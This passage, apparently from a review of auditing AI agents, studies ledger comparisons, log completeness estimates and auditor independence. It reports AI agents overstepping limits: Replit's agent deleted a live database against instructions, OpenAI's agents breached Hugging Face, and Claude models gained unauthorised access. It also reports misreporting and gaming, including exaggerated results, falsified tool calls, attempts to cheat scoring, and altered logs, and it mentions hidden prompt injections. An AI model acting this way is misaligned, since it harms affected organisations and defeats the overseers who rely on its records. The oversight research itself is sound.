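A program has to compare the ledger with the original record. When the researchers gave the model readers both, the share of faults the readers named changed by no more than two percentage points on the Claude runs. On the GPT-5.5 runs, the share that Claude named fell by six points. The readers mostly quoted the agent's own words from the ledger, which shows that the model wrote them but not that they are true.

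The program also needs a list of exemptions, because a harness legitimately writes some text that never reaches the model, such as the note mini-swe-agent adds when a run ends. The exemptions depend on a unit's position in the record and never on its content, since a dishonest harness could otherwise copy the exempt wording.

### How well the comparison worked

The researchers ran progressively more realistic tests:

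| Test | Alterations found | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude runs, with the unaltered original available | 98 of 115 | Not measured |
| DeepSeek runs, one record at a time | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the exemptions named in advance, 1 of 115 with later ones |
| GPT-5.5 runs, one record at a time, with all rules fixed in advance | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs on two more harnesses, with the same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

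The Claude runs are the weakest evidence because the program compared each record with an unaltered original, which an auditor normally doesn't have, and because the researchers had written the rules using these records. In the DeepSeek runs, the program checked one record at a time and found 43 of 44 omissions, all 28 changed messages and 38 of 43 inventions.

The false alarms in the DeepSeek runs show why the rules have to be fixed beforehand. With only the exemptions the researchers had named in advance, the program flagged 37 of 115 clean records. Most of the flagged records contained a final tool output that the harness had never sent back to the model. The researchers had already exempted such outputs for one record format, and then did the same for two more. This reduced the false alarms to one, but a rule written to fit the records it is tested on will look accurate.

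In the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers committed to every rule before any record existed, and the program still raised no false alarms. This is the best evidence that the method would work on an unfamiliar record. Even with no false alarms in 84 records, the true rate could be about 3%, so an auditor who compared thousands of records should expect some false alarms.

The zero counts only units in the harness's record that had no match in the ledger. In the other direction, the program flagged 15 of the 84 records for missing content. All 15 were SWE-agent records that did lack tool calls.

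A program could also avoid false alarms by rarely flagging anything. To check for this, Dai and colleagues compared 199 clean records with the ledger of a different task, and the program flagged every one. They also gave a model the rules and had it try to add inventions that the program would miss. This exposed one gap, which they closed, but the fix caused a few more false alarms.

The proxy added about a millisecond to each call. The ledger needed only slightly more storage than the harness's records, although the version the researchers kept took up 2.8 times as much. The code was about 230 lines long, excluding the rules for each record format. Delay, storage and code size are therefore unlikely to be the main obstacles to keeping such a record.

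A second record also lets an auditor calculate the share of an agent's actions that appear in its log, one of the measures of auditability that Nian and colleagues propose. In the 28 SWE-agent runs with GPT-5.5, the saved records contained 375 of the 412 tool calls, or 91%.

#### If the harness misleads the model

A harness could write false information in its record and give the same information to the model. The false text would pass through the proxy and appear in the ledger, so the ledger would match the harness's record.

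In a test of 14 runs, Dai and colleagues replaced the output of any failed test with a passing result before the model or the record received it. This happened in 11 of the runs. The copies of the model's messages contained the false result, but the ledger also contained the test process's exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes to show whether it succeeded. The exit codes exposed the false result in all 11 runs, and the same check flagged none of 14 normal runs.

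A similar problem could arise if the firm's harness reported to the document agent that an email had gone to the outside lawyer when it had gone to a newspaper. The model might then accurately repeat that false report in its messages. An auditor who compared only those messages with the agent's log would find no discrepancy.

### Gaps in the independent record

All the runs were coding tasks that lasted at most seven minutes, and the researchers operated the whole system themselves. The results may not apply to agents that work for days, rely on long-term memory or act mainly through outside services. A record of local processes can show that a program contacted a mail server, but not what the server delivered. To find that out, the auditor would need the mail gateway's log or a receipt from the receiving service.

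The final tool output of a run is another weak point, because the proxy never handles it if the harness stops before sending it to the model. In the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, the only changed message that the program missed was a final test output in which someone had replaced "FAILED" with "PASSED". The exit code could reveal such a change, but most outputs contain details that an exit code does not. For example, if the final output gave the recipient of an email, an exit code of zero would confirm only that the mail program reported success.

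The method also assumes that the harness cannot write to the ledger or reach the model except through the proxy. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers enforced this by blocking all of the harness's network connections except the one to the proxy. An auditor of a real deployment would need evidence of similar isolation, because calls that bypass the proxy could be missing from both records.

The most serious limit is that the operator usually controls the ledger. A firm that runs both the harness and the proxy could change both records to match, so comparing them would give little assurance to a client who distrusts the firm.

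The provider's copies of the model calls can partly solve this problem, because the operator cannot change them. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls in the 84 runs, and every one matched the ledger byte for byte. When they later added two more harnesses, the provider returned copies of only 426 of the 584 calls. Those copies also matched, but the other 158 calls had no outside copy to check against.

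The researchers collected the copies for the original 84 runs within a day. An auditor who arrives weeks later would depend on how long the provider keeps them. The copies also cover only what the model received and wrote, so an auditor could not use them to detect a change to the ledger's list of processes and files.

### Counting actions when every record has gaps

The comparison works best if the independent record is complete, but an auditor may instead have several logs that each lost some entries. Numbering the events is one way to detect the losses. In *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for recording multi-agent systems, recorders outside the agents number every event on each channel, such as tool calls or messages between agents. If entries 41 and 43 exist but 42 does not, the auditor knows that something is missing. This method can't reveal missing events on a channel without a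 recorder, because those events are never numbered.

Theodoro uses capture-recapture, a statistical method biologists use to estimate animal populations. It relies on the overlap between incomplete lists. Suppose the agent's logs contain 80 actions, and the final state of the affected systems shows evidence of 60, with 48 on both lists. The logs therefore captured 48 of the 60 actions visible in the final state, or 80%. If they captured the same share of all actions, the total was 100. The two lists together contain 92 different actions, so about eight are missing from both.

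In a live test, two programs replayed recorded agent sessions while Theodoro repeatedly stopped and restarted the software that forwarded their logs. The 95% confidence interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs because of problems with their data. If all 23 count as failures, the success rate falls just below the method's 90% target. Without evidence of the final state, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs.

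The estimate depends on the logs capturing the same share of actions whether or not those actions leave a lasting trace. Theodoro tested what happens when this and other assumptions fail by deleting entries from complete logs. The table shows how often each method's 95% interval contained the true number:

| Missing records | Estimate from overlapping logs | Numbered events |
|---|---|---|
| Entries lost one at a time, at random | 95% | 94% |
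| Heavier losses among actions that the final state does not show | 25% | 95% |
| Entries lost in blocks of 12 | 57% | 0% |
| 5% of actions bypass the gateway that numbers them | 93% | 0.2% |

Neither method is reliable in every case, and a wrong estimate may look just as precise as a correct one. An auditor has to find out beforehand how the system could lose records. Matching entries across logs can also introduce errors, since two emails with the same recipient and attachment may look like one action unless each has its own identifier.

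An estimate also cannot identify the missing actions. If the auditor estimates that eight emails appear in none of the logs, the firm's claim to have logged everything is doubtful. But the auditor cannot determine whether those emails had grants, so the estimate neither supports nor contradicts the March claim.

### Declaring what a record covers

Even a complete log may contain incomplete observations, such as the truncated web pages in the register that Ghanem and Al-Bander cite. Signatures and trusted hardware cannot correct this, because nobody altered anything.

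Similar gaps occur in agents' records. In some DeepSeek runs, a harness called cline sent the model only the first 8,000 characters of a long tool output but kept the full text in its record. An auditor who relied on that record could wrongly conclude the model had read the whole output. In six of the GPT-5.5 runs, cline's record held a shortened version of a file the model had received in full.

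Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore require every record that an audit opinion depends on to declare its scope in three fields:

- whether the observation finished
- the population from which the record comes
- what its writer excluded, with a reason for each kind of exclusion

The idea comes from Joel Hillier of Certisyn, which keeps the register. For the firm's gateway log, the population might be all external email from the agent's account between 1 and 31 March. The exclusions might be messages that the gateway's spam filter rejected before they were logged.

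If a record does not declare its scope, the auditor may use it only for conclusions about the events it records. For example, a gateway log without a declared scope could prove that the email of 6 March left the firm, but it could not support a claim about every email in March, even if trusted hardware had produced the log.

Ghanem and Al-Bander keep a record's declared scope separate from its grade of evidence, which measures how hard the record is to alter without detection. Trusted hardware can faithfully record an observation that is only partial, and someone can tamper with the record of a complete one. The auditor reports both the grade and the share of important records that have a declared scope.

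A declaration can itself be wrong, since its writer may not know about a route that bypasses the gateway, or may conceal one. Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol lets a third party work out the exclusions again from the stated population. An auditor could also send test emails through each route the agent can use and check that they all appear in the gateway log.

They apply a similar rule to the auditor's own tools. If anyone has measured a tool's detection rate, the report must also give its false alarm rate, because a tool that flags every record would have a perfect detection rate.

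## How much can investigators reconstruct in practice?

An investigator with good records still has to read them correctly and recognise when they don't settle a question. Researchers have mostly tested separate parts of this work. Wang and colleagues catalogued 26 benchmarks and datasets about the steps in agents' runs, and none of them tests the complete chain of evidence and actions behind a result.

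### Right answers without evidence

Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, gave two language models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the job of a forensic investigator. The records came from agents working in a simulated bank. Before each tool call, the agents had to explain what they were doing and cite the inputs they relied on, using short identifiers such as "in-3". The researchers selected 64 actions by a fixed rule and asked three questions about one value in each, such as the account number that received a payment:

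1. Does the value appear in the user's own request?
2. Which earlier records from outside sources contain it?
3. Which of those records did the agent cite?

In one case, an agent read a bill with an account number on it, sent money to that account and cited "in-3". The tool log is enough to answer the second question because it contains the text of the bill. To answer the third, the investigator also needs a table showing that "in-3" refers to the bill. Without the table, the investigator can make a good guess that it does, but should report that the evidence is insufficient.

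The answer to the third question depended on this table in 28 of the 64 cases:

| Reader | Table supplied? | Correct and supported | Correctly declined to answer | Unsupported | Unsupported but matched the full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | No | 0 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| Luna | Yes | 21 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Sonnet | No | 0 | 2 | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet | Yes | 24 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Even without the table, Sonnet searched the log and found every earlier record containing the value in all 64 cases. Its mistake was that it stated which record the agent had cited without being able to determine this.

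A test that only compared the answers with the full record would have missed most of this problem. Across all 64 cases, supplying the table raised the number of Sonnet's answers that matched the full record from 46 to 49, but it raised the number that the supplied evidence justified from 26 to 49. A second reader would not reliably catch the error either, because in 11 cases without the table, both models gave the same unsupported answer, which happened to be right.

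In a separate experiment, Yun and colleagues tested whether the agent's own account helped readers find the records containing the value. Luna answered correctly in 60 cases with only the tool log and in 55 with the account added, while Sonnet answered correctly in 64 and 63. These differences are small enough to be chance, but they show no sign that the account helped.

A simple program that matched text and looked up identifiers handled every case correctly, including those where it should decline to answer. Auditors should therefore use a program for such questions where possible. Even with the table, each model gave an unjustified answer to the third question in 15 of the 64 cases.

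The researchers removed the table deliberately, so the study does not show how often real logs lack one. It also covers only 13 tasks in one simulated bank and tested no human investigators. But the email case has a similar gap, because the log entry for tx-31 has no identifier linking it to other logs. An auditor who paired it with a likely-looking grant would make the same mistake as Sonnet.

### Which failures show, and when?

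An investigator who knows only that a run failed must first find the step that caused the failure. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared what automated auditors could detect before, during and after a run. It is also the source of the 1,187 agent configurations behind the over-privilege claim discussed earlier.

Before a run, an auditor can check the configuration for unnecessary permissions. A language model did this somewhat better than the five security rules, with an F1 score of 0.695 against 0.648 on the configurations where both gave a result.

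During a run, the auditor can try to predict failure from the steps so far. The researchers tested this on 376 coding runs and 660 customer-service runs. A quarter of the way through the coding runs, a method that used the links between steps had an AUC of 0.742, but one that used only the size of the run so far scored 0.794, because failed runs tended to be shorter. A live monitor also couldn't detect when a run was a quarter finished. On the customer-service runs, no method reached 0.70 at any stage, even with the finished record.

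An auditor can use a language model to look for the decisive mistake in a failed run. In 126 failed runs where people had labelled that mistake, GPT-5.5 identified the right step 45.2% of the time, compared with 11.9% for random guessing and 21.1% for the best method without a language model. Two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, scored between 45.2% and 50.0% in repeated tests. A model's answer can help an auditor decide where to start reading, but it is wrong too often to be used to assign blame.

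These scores don't show whether the errors came from the models or the records. The models received at most 1,500 characters of each step, so some of the evidence they needed may have been missing. More generally, Zhao and colleagues point out that a sparse record can lead to the same audit score as a weak method.

### Recovering authorship without a log

Sometimes only the agents' text survives, for instance after someone copies it into a report. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a watermark called implicit execution tracing that lets an auditor identify which agent wrote which part.

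Each agent has its own secret key. As the agent writes, the key makes some tokens slightly more likely and others slightly less, in a pattern that also depends on the preceding words. The auditor has all the keys and scores each stretch of text against every agent's pattern. The auditor marks a boundary wherever the best match changes from one agent to another, and assigns each segment to an agent.

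With teams of four to six agents, this method attributed 82 to 87% of tokens correctly. Other watermarks adapted to the same task reached up to 84%. Two language models that tried to divide up unmarked text got less than a third right.

The researchers then removed the agents' names from records of failed runs and asked which agent had caused the failure. With the watermark, the answer was right in 21.5 to 24.5% of cases, depending on how they put the question. Without it, the rate was 0 to 4.2%, which is unsurprising because the record no longer contained any names to choose from. When the researchers left the names in, watermarked records gave the right agent in 33 to 54% of cases. The watermark therefore recovers roughly half of the accuracy lost when names are removed, but an auditor would still blame the wrong agent in more than three-quarters of cases.

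Even perfect attribution of text could not replace a log. If the document agent's email carried a watermark, an auditor could tell that the agent had written it, but not who had approved it, which files the agent had read or whether the email was sent. *TRACE* (2026) points out that a text watermark is largely lost when software turns an agent's decision into a tool call. Often only one tool makes sense at a given step, so the choice of tool can't carry a hidden signal. Some newer watermarks mark the agent's choices instead of its words, but an auditor needs a record of those choices to find the mark.

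The method also requires every agent to add its watermark, and heavy rewriting weakens the signal. Nian, Cao and colleagues did not test what happens if someone deliberately removes or forges the watermark. It may still help when a log is lost.

### Replit: the customer's view

In real incidents, investigators have no known correct account to check their findings against, and the evidence available depends on who is investigating. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application on Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission. According to his posts on X, the agent then deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and about as many companies.

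Lemkin had his conversation with the agent and could see the state of his application. Replit ran the harness and hosted the database, so it could have held the records of the commands and any backups. In the conversation, the agent wrote that it had acted without permission because it "panicked". It also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

The agent's account was therefore right about the deletion and wrong about the recovery. The motive it gave is much harder to check, because a model can produce a plausible one whenever a user asks, and nothing in Lemkin's records could confirm it.

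Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on X that the agent had deleted data from the live database and called this unacceptable. He announced a separation between development and live databases and a mode that let users plan with the agent without it changing anything. He also promised a review of exactly what had happened.

The deletion was not in dispute after that. The public exchange did not establish what text the model had received just before the deletion, or whether that text still included Lemkin's instruction. An investigator would need Replit's copy of that text to decide whether the model ignored the instruction or did not receive it. Neither Lemkin nor Masad mentioned an outsider checking the logs.

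### Anthropic: the provider's view

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which describes how attackers used Claude against about 30 organisations. Anthropic had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and investigated for ten days. It concluded that a few of the intrusions had succeeded and that AI had done 80 to 90% of the work. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

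As the provider, Anthropic had the requests from the attackers' accounts and Claude's replies. These records can show what Claude proposed and what results the attackers' software sent back to it. But the attackers controlled that software, and the best evidence of what happened to each target was in the target's own systems.

Claude sometimes exaggerated its results. Anthropic reported that Claude claimed to have obtained login details that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. A count of successful intrusions based on Claude's claims would therefore have been too high.

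Anthropic notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities, but its public report did not name the victims. Security researchers also criticised the lack of indicators of compromise, technical traces such as network addresses that other organisations can search for in their own logs. Outsiders could therefore do little to check who was responsible or how much of the work the AI had done. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its description of the attack's speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second.

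### OpenAI and Hugging Face: two sets of records

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure. This incident left much better evidence because both companies had records. At first, neither company knew that the other was investigating the same events.

Hugging Face used a log of more than 17,000 of an attacker's actions to reconstruct the timeline of the attack and identify the credentials involved, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026). The company could tell that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but not which model the system used or who was running it. It brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement.

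Hugging Face wanted to analyse the log with AI, but the commercial models it first tried blocked the requests for containing real attack data. It switched to an open-weight model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

OpenAI had records of what its agents had done, but had not connected them with the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, before the attack began. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test in which agents were using an internal system as a message board. The on-call team advised that the test could continue. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the system offline and preserved its storage, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the messages mattered.

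The two companies connected their investigations on 20 July. After another alert on 19 July, OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at a third company. It contacted Hugging Face and learned that two of the credentials had already been replaced in response to the attack. Hugging Face had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. Because the companies had collected their evidence separately, these matches are strong evidence that they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

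Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page report with OpenAI's short update in late July. Hugging Face later corrected how long it said the attack had lasted, as Dubach explains in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The recovered activity covered about four and a half days, about two and a half of them inside Hugging Face's infrastructure. Such a correction affects which logs an investigator has to examine.

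#### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI also let outsiders examine its records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both of which study risks from AI. The three researchers took no payment, but OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

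They had two main sets of records:

| Record | Amount | Estimated coverage | Signs of tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' transcripts, including their reasoning | About 1,300 | A little over 90% of agents' activity on the message board | At least 96 transcripts contain altered tool calls |
| Message board | About 1.2 million entries | At least 95% of unauthorised messages sent through the same internal system | Agents tried to change or delete entries, with no known success |

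To estimate how complete the transcripts were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the actions that had written them. Comparing two records this way can expose omissions in an agent's log, but OpenAI supplied both records, so the investigators could not detect activity missing from both. The 95% figure for the message board is OpenAI's own estimate, which Wijk and colleagues found plausible but did not investigate closely.

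The altered tool calls show why an auditor cannot treat even an unredacted transcript as a faithful record. In one transcript, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have returned "SPOOFTEST". All the alterations the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognise. They looked for subtler ones and found none, but could not rule them out. Dai and colleagues' experiments suggest that skilful changes are easy to miss.

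The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them. They still established a detailed sequence of events. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

They could also say more about motive than Lemkin could, because they had the reasoning the agents wrote while working rather than an explanation given afterwards. Many agents wrote that they wanted to learn how the test's scoring software worked so they could cheat it. The agents wanted to falsify their tool calls but showed little interest in falsifying their reasoning. This makes the reasoning better evidence than the agent's apology in the Replit case, though it still does not prove what caused the behaviour.

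#### Who read the evidence?

No person could have read all this material in six days, because many transcripts were millions of tokens long. The investigators therefore delegated much of the analysis to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Those agents wrote well over a thousand pages and made errors that took some time to find. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading.

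Wijk and colleagues checked what they could by hand but had to rely substantially on the AI's judgment. They noticed no deliberate deception by the analysis agents, but weren't confident that they would have detected it. They are less certain of their understanding of the incident than they would be for a smaller one that people could investigate themselves.

The published accounts differ on some details. OpenAI reports that an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while Wijk and colleagues describe an agent finding two working ones that day. Both figures could be right if they count different things, but an investigator would have to check the transcripts to find out.

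#### What remained outside the review

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The review therefore did not cover the agents' earlier use of message boards in training, which began in May, or their compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. It also did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company responded.

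The investigators did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not verify its claims. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped validate key findings, but it was advising OpenAI and its lawyers. Investigators can use Hugging Face's records to confirm much of what happened on Hugging Face's servers, but not what OpenAI's staff knew or when.

The two companies had little public dispute about intent. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm. On the separate question of responsibility, OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, but the agreed questions did not cover why its staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June.

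## What makes the auditor independent?

The three researchers who examined OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face attack took no payment from the company, but the AI that did much of their analysis ran on the same model as some of the agents under investigation.

Professional codes for accountants mostly deal with ties between people. An auditor must be free of interests and relationships that could compromise their judgement, and the answer is either yes or no. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that audits of AI agents need a graded answer to two separate questions: who controls the auditor, and how much technology the auditor shares with the agent. They score each from 0 to 3:

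| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor shares with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | The same model, prompts, filters, tools and hosting |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | Tools, filters or hosting, but with a different version of the model |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party engages and pays | At most a cloud service, with a different model family, vendor and tools |
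| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable rights of access | No learned component and no data path, and outsiders can verify this |

Most outside audits of algorithms today have a control grade of 2, and Ghanem and Al-Bander write that auditors at grade 3 "barely exist".

Existing rules rarely address whether an auditor shares technology with the agent it audits. New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but it defines an auditor's independence only in terms of control. A UK government toolkit from September 2026 suggests testing by people "independent from the AI project team", but doesn't specify how independent they should be. A company could meet either standard with outside testers who use the same model as the agent they are testing.

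An auditor is less independent when it resembles the agent it checks, because similar systems tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose one of the papers in the document agent's folder contained a hidden instruction to email the press. If an AI auditor built on the same model later read that paper, the instruction might mislead it too. Models also tend to prefer text they would have written themselves, so the auditor might find the agent's explanation more convincing than it should.

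To compare the two systems, an auditor has to know what each one was running at the time. A component's name and version may not be enough. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite, for example, a package of safety filters that loaded without most of its rules and gave no warning. If either side withholds this information, their scheme limits the grade for shared technology to 1.

An ordinary program that compares every delivered email with the grant log doesn't use a model, so it cannot have a model's blind spots. It can still share a source of data with the agent. If both read files through software that cuts off long documents, both will miss the end. The person who wrote the program may also have misunderstood the policy in the same way as the person who configured the agent.

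### The weakest-link rule

The scheme also grades the evidence by who could alter the records undetected, and the overall grade is the lowest of the three grades. An auditor appointed by a regulator would therefore get an overall grade of 0 if they used the agent's own model to read the agent's account of itself.

The argument for this rule is that someone who wants an undeserved good report needs only one way to get it. An auditor under the company's control may sign anything, one that is too similar to the agent will miss what the agent missed, and altered evidence can support any conclusion. A high grade for one of the three doesn't make up for a weakness in another, and an average would hide that weakness.

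### Why similar AI auditors add little

A firm might try to make up for the similarity by using more AI auditors. How much this helps depends on how correlated their mistakes are.

Suppose *n* reviewers each miss a fault with probability *p*, and *r* is the correlation between the misses of any two of them. Score a miss as 1 and a catch as 0. The variance of one reviewer's score is *p*(1 − *p*). For the average score of all *n* reviewers, the variance is:

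*p*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*

The term with *r* is there because correlated mistakes do not cancel out when averaged. If the reviewers were independent, *r* would be 0 and the variance of the average would be *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. To find out how many independent reviewers the group is worth, call that number *m* and set *p*(1 − *p*)/*m* equal to the expression above. This gives:

*m* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

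With a correlation *r* of 0.44, nine reviewers are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44), or about two, independent ones. Adding more reviewers hardly helps, because the equivalent number, *m*, can never exceed 1/*r*, which here is about 2.3.

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated the correlation of 0.44 from a study by Guneet Kohli, in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth about two independent votes. Because they worked backwards from that result, the formula's agreement with the study doesn't test the formula. Kohli's judges scored generated text, so their correlation may differ from that of AI auditors examining an agent's records.

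Similar problems occur without any shared technology. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson studied 27 programs that different people wrote independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Some inputs are hard, and they may be hard for a human auditor too.

### A worked catch rate

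Reliability engineers estimate what share of a component's failures has a cause that would also disable its backup. Ghanem and Al-Bander apply this method to an agent and its AI auditor and assume that each misses 10% of faults. If the auditor is from the same model family as the agent, they assume that 90% of the auditor's misses have causes it shares with the agent.

An agent might miss 1,000 of the 10,000 faults it should have flagged, 900 of them for reasons it shares with the auditor, which misses the same 900. Of the other 9,100 faults, the agent and the auditor each miss 100 independently, so both miss only about one. The auditor therefore catches about 99 of the agent's 1,000 misses, or 9.9%. If all their mistakes were independent, it would catch 900.

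The agent and the auditor both miss 0.09 of all faults for shared reasons. Each independently misses any given remaining fault with probability (0.10 − 0.09)/0.91, or about 0.011. The probability that both miss a fault is then 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.011², or about 0.0901, so the auditor misses 0.0901/0.10, or 90.1%, of the faults the agent missed.

Someone also has to report what the auditor catches. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that an internal team reports a caught fault with probability 0.6, perhaps because its managers don't want to hear about it. The team then reports 0.6 × 9.9%, or 5.9%, of the agent's misses.

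The catch rate rises quickly as the auditor and the agent share less:

| Grade for shared technology | Assumed share of misses with shared causes | Share of the agent's misses that the auditor catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9.9% |
| 1 | 70% | 29.0% |
| 2 | 46% | 50.9% |
| 3 | 5% | 85.9% |

They then apply the model to audits of the invented invoice-checking agent. Besides the deleted warning, its possible faults include a planted instruction that suppresses a warning, a duplicate invoice with a changed payee, and secret coordination between the agent and an AI auditor. The table gives the chance of detecting and reporting whichever fault is hardest for that audit to find. The grades are for control, shared technology and evidence, in that order:

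| Audit | Grades | Overall | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model family, witnessed logs | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 8.9% |
| Internal team, different technology, attested records | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 51.6% |
| Outside firm, different model family, witnessed logs | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 45.8% |
| Outside firm, different technology, attested records | 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 77.3% |

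Under these assumptions, a company gains little by hiring an outside firm that uses the same model family as the agent. An internal team with different technology and better records does nearly six times as well.

### Can the model's numbers be trusted?

Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the model's inputs rather than measuring them on a real agent, and they warn readers not to treat the resulting figures as expected detection rates. With other plausible values for the share of common causes and the chance of reporting, the 5.9% could be anywhere from 2.0% to 15.7%. The model also leaves out faults that human auditors find themselves and has no penalty for false alarms.

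The zero in the top row of the table follows from the assumption that an auditor cannot detect a rewritten log or secret coordination from the provider's logs, so it does not depend on those two inputs.

In the shared-cause model, some faults are missed by every reviewer of the same kind, so a larger panel of them can never catch those faults. Taiko Toeda, who replicated the calculations, pointed out that the number of such faults can't be determined from the correlation between pairs of reviewers. With a 10% miss rate and a correlation of 0.44, the shared-cause model predicts that nine reviewers would all miss 4.64% of faults. A model in which faults vary in difficulty fits the same two figures but predicts 0.94%. Only tests with at least three reviewers could distinguish between the two models.

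The weakest-link rule has its own problem, which Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge. The three scales measure different things, so a 2 for control may not be worth as much as a 2 for evidence. In the table of audits, for example, the internal team with different technology has a lower overall grade than the outside firm in the next row, but a higher detection rate. Splitting one level of one scale into two would also change the overall grades of some audits, even though the audits themselves had not changed.

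They also compared the minimum with other ways of combining the grades, using all 64 possible combinations. An average overstated the worst-case protection in 92.2% of them, and the minimum did so in 26.6%. Multiplying the grades overstated it in only 15.6% and ranked the audits slightly better. Ghanem and Al-Bander keep the minimum partly because it is easy to read and points to the weakest part of the audit. They require auditors to publish all three grades, which is sensible because a single number leaves out so much.

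One proposal for replacing the assumptions with measurements is to plant known faults in test agents and see how well AI auditors find them when they share more or less technology with those agents. Until someone does this, the model is a good reason to ask which technology an auditor shares with the agent, but not a good basis for setting a pass mark.

### AI auditors and the person who signs

Despite these problems, auditors have a strong reason to use AI. An agent can produce far more records than people can read, and a small sample can easily miss a rare violation. AI auditors can check every record continuously.

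Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search on this scale. During security tests, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, which it disclosed on 30 July.

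That scan relied on an AI agent's search for the relevant transcripts, which missed a set of runs with internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while assembling transcripts to share with the nonprofit METR. The missing set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

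No human team could have read 9.2 million transcripts, but Claude was reviewing the behaviour of Claude models, so it may have shared some of their blind spots. It also read only the 2% of transcripts that the first scan flagged, so the result depended on that scan flagging the right ones. An outside auditor could test both stages by planting known incidents among the transcripts and have another company's model review a sample.

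An AI auditor also needs auditing, and Ghanem and Al-Bander grade it on the same three things: who controls it, what it shares with the systems that produced the records, and whether anyone could have altered the logs of its work. Even if an independent firm supplied the AI auditor, it may run on the audited company's machines or use that company's credentials. Instructions hidden in the records may also change its conclusions.

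Professional audit firms have not fully solved this problem either. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a 2025 Financial Reporting Council review of automated tools at the six largest UK audit firms. The review found that none of the firms formally monitored how the tools affected audit quality, and only one had any indicators for this.

The protocol lets AI gather evidence and suggest explanations, but a named person must sign the opinion and have the authority to withhold it. This gives the client somebody to hold responsible. If the signer also repeats some of the important checks, the audit gains a reviewer who shares none of the agent's technology. A signer who reads only the AI auditor's summary adds accountability but may not catch the auditor's mistakes.

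For the email of 6 March, a signatory could compare the grant log with the gateway's delivery record in a few minutes. After an investigation as large as the one into the Hugging Face attack, the signatory should state in the opinion which conclusions a person checked against the original records.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work with Anthropic shows how the terms of access can change an outside reviewer's position. Most of this work concerns risks from models rather than particular past actions, but an auditor of agents would have to settle the same questions about access.

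In early 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. According to the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR's access included internal models and their raw chains of thought, the unedited reasoning a model writes as it works. An auditor with this kind of access could examine how an agent behaved instead of relying on the company's summary.

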